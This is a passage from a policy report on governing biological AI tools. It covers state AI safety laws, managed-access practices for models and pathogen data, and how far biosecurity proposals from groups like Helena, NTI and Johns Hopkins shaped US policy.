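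These ideas resemble the law that *AI and biosecurity* proposed in 2024, which also included independent evaluators and thresholds set in advance. But Anthropic and the Belfer Center would apply them to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, while the 2024 proposal was for biological models.

#### California and New York

Two states now have binding rules for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarize its assessments when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

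The law requires developers to consider, among other risks, whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon. But each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the law does not let the state block a model's release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also treats help with biological weapons as a severe risk. It has the same revenue threshold, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

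Neither law covers small biological AI tools. Training Evo 2 took about a fortieth of California's threshold for computing power, and a university laboratory would not meet the $500 million revenue test. AlphaFold 3's developer easily meets that test, but the model falls far below the computing threshold. California's law uses the same general computing threshold as Biden's order but omits the order's lower threshold for biology.

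The laws could still have an indirect effect. If a large company's chatbot can run a protein design program, the company's assessment of the chatbot may have to cover what the two can do together.

### Who checks users now

Some companies and database operators were already checking users before NTI published its framework for managed access. Carter and Butchello write that the framework draws on these practices, many of which had little to do with biosecurity.

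#### Virus sequences at GISAID

GISAID is an international database where scientists share data on influenza and other viruses. To see the data, they must register with an institutional email address and accept the terms of use. The access agreement for its influenza database dates from 2011, more than a decade before the first proposals on AI.

The virologist in Ghana could probably join easily with a public health laboratory's email address, while a hobbyist with only a personal account could not. This requirement is close to NTI's standard of an "identifiable, legitimate user" and is similarly weak against a malicious scientist with a real job.

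#### Designs that evade DNA screening

In the second case, some of the data and software from Microsoft's study of AI-designed proteins could help someone evade DNA screening. So in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it would work with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to provide tiered access to this material.

Carter and Butchello describe rules that an unnamed small organization was considering for very similar material. It would verify each applicant's identity, confirm some connection to the life sciences, and ask for a reasonable explanation for wanting access. Applicants would also sign an agreement that depended on which files they wanted. The organization expected to spend staff time checking every user and worried about legal fees.

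These rules suit biosecurity better than the noncommercial-only rule for AlphaFold 3's weights. A university student can qualify under that rule but a vaccine company's virologist cannot, so it protects Google DeepMind's business at least as much as the public. EvolutionaryScale similarly opens a smaller version of ESM3 to academics and offers the main model through an API.

Other developers could copy the simpler checks with little effort. Hugging Face, a website that hosts many AI models, already lets developers require users to register and accept a license.

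#### What funders do

Funders have also started to use managed access, though not always for security. One small foundation in the NTI case studies shares datasets for training biological models. It removes sequences that match known pathogens and toxins, then gives passwords mostly to people it already knows. The passwords are meant mainly to protect the contributing scientists' right to publish first or apply for patents.

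An international funder of vaccine research plans to set rules in its contracts for sharing models and data. This could work better than a voluntary framework because laboratories would have to accept the rules to get the money.

#### Whether any government requires it

No US law requires developers of biological AI tools to check their users, and no other government appears to require it either. Government has imposed limits in narrower cases. For example, one national laboratory kept its epidemic model closed because its federal sponsor told it to. Agencies that want a forecast now ask the laboratory to run the model, and its staff brief them on the results. The group told NTI that the decision would have been much harder without the sponsor's guidance.

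The Genesis Mission is a federal program to build a shared AI platform for science. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the order creating the program requires the Department of Energy to vet outside users carefully. This rule covers only the government's own platform, but smaller laboratories could put risky tools there if the department agreed to host them.

Someone would have to decide which tools a wider rule should cover. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that it is still unclear which tools to cover, who should manage access, and who should receive it, because security experts have not told developers which specific threats to prevent. It suggests that settling these questions would take an interagency task force or a new central agency. NTI answered some of them in a framework published four months later but did not put anyone in charge.

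Biological data has even less protection. Hopkins wanted CAISI to identify biological datasets that could increase pandemic risk, and to make managed access to them a condition of federal funding. The AI Action Plan calls for secure computing environments for restricted federal data but does not call for restricting pathogen data.

### Did the proposals influence policy?

Several organizations say the government took up their ideas. The best evidence of this would be a policy that cites the proposal. Shared wording can also be persuasive, particularly if it is unusual. A policy that merely came after the proposal is weak evidence, because many groups were asking for the same things.

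#### Helena and the 2023 order

Helena says its statement and the discussions around it "influenced U.S. executive orders on AI", but it does not identify any passage that changed as a result. The timing fits, and the government officials who met in Bellagio could have shared the ideas with the White House privately.

The order's wording offers little evidence that Helena influenced it. Section 4.4, which deals with biological threats, cites no outside organization and uses none of Helena's distinctive phrases, such as "digital-to-physical frontier" or "Know Your Order".

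The content overlaps more, but usually with an important difference:

- Helena wanted governments to make DNA screening mandatory. The order told officials to "encourage" companies to screen, and required only federally funded scientists to buy from those that did. That funding condition was an idea from 2006.
- Helena suggested identity checks for users of powerful AI models. The order proposed them for foreign customers of US cloud computing companies, to prevent cyberattacks.
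- Helena asked for public-private task forces at the highest level of government. The order created an advisory board with members from industry and universities, but its subject was critical infrastructure.
- Both wanted tests of AI models and of DNA screening systems. Testing for weaknesses is standard practice in computer security, so two groups could easily have had this idea separately.

Helena may well have helped persuade officials that an order about AI should cover biology, but the only public evidence is that the order came after Helena's work and resembled it in places. An early draft of the order, or an official's on-the-record account of how the section came about, would be much better evidence.

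#### Johns Hopkins, NTI and the Action Plan

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has a somewhat better case for having influenced policy. In March 2025, it asked the Trump administration to have the AI Safety Institute develop biosecurity tests and to keep the DNA screening framework (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Four months later, the administration's Action Plan included both kinds of measure. The Center describes several of the plan's provisions as among its main recommendations.

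Hopkins also explains that those provisions could have come from the government's own documents. The DNA screening provision resembles one in Trump's May 2025 order on biological research, which renewed a requirement from Biden's order. The provision on testing advanced AI systems matches the announcement that created CAISI.

NTI had also asked for the plan to strengthen DNA screening, and its *Public Comment Response to RFI* urged the government to lead international work on screening and AI safety. The plan calls for working with allies so that other countries adopt screening too. Both organizations probably helped keep biosecurity on the agenda of an administration that was cutting other AI rules, but it is impossible to say which of them, if either, changed the plan.

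#### Where the evidence is stronger

In its 2024 request for advice, the AI Safety Institute cited one outside effort, the protein designers' voluntary pledge to evaluate their models. The institute was only asking questions and did not make the pledge a rule.

A proposal also has a clear influence when its author carries it out. Jassi Pannu, who had been asking for tests of biological models, did the safety evaluation for Evo 2. Other developers can probably learn more about how to test a model from that evaluation than from another recommendation to Congress.

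Four members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology sit in Congress. This gives the commission unusually direct access to lawmakers, which makes its claims about legislation more believable.

Government policy also influenced some of the proposals. Crook used the 2023 order to decide which models a university committee would review, and the Johns Hopkins Center adopted the order's 10²³ threshold as one reason to examine a model more closely. A number that appears in both a proposal and a policy may therefore have originated in the policy.

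In the table below, "weak" means that a policy came after the proposal and resembles it. "Moderate" means that there is also a known route by which the idea could have reached the policy's writers, and "strong" means that officials cited the idea or its author took part.

| Idea | Main proposers | Status in late 2026 | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| University review of AI models | Crook; Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Encouraged in the 2024 research policy, dropped in July 2026 | None: the White House raised the idea first |
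| Independent review of risky pathogen research | Helena; Institute for Progress | Required for federally funded laboratory work | Weak |
| Government tests of general-purpose models | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Voluntary, through CAISI | Weak: earlier government documents contain the same idea |
| Tests of biological AI tools | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; Moulange and Rose | Voluntary and rare | Strong for Evo 2, weak for federal policy |
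| Voluntary pledge to evaluate biological models | Protein designers | In place, but few models have a reported test | Strong: the AI Safety Institute cited it |
| Mandatory testing of biological models before release | Hopkins and colleagues; *AI and biosecurity* | Not adopted | None |
| Managed access to biological tools | NTI; Feldman and colleagues | Voluntary, at some companies and databases | None so far: the best-known examples are older than the frameworks |
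| Limits on new pathogen data | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; Bloomfield and colleagues | No general federal rule | None |
| DNA screening | Helena; NTI; Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Required for federal grantees, with full effect from October 2027 | Moderate for the groups together, weak for any one of them |
| Screening of experiments in automated laboratories | Alexanian | No general federal rule | None |
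| A single federal biosecurity body | National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Not created, though a Senate bill calls for a plan to consolidate oversight | Moderate |
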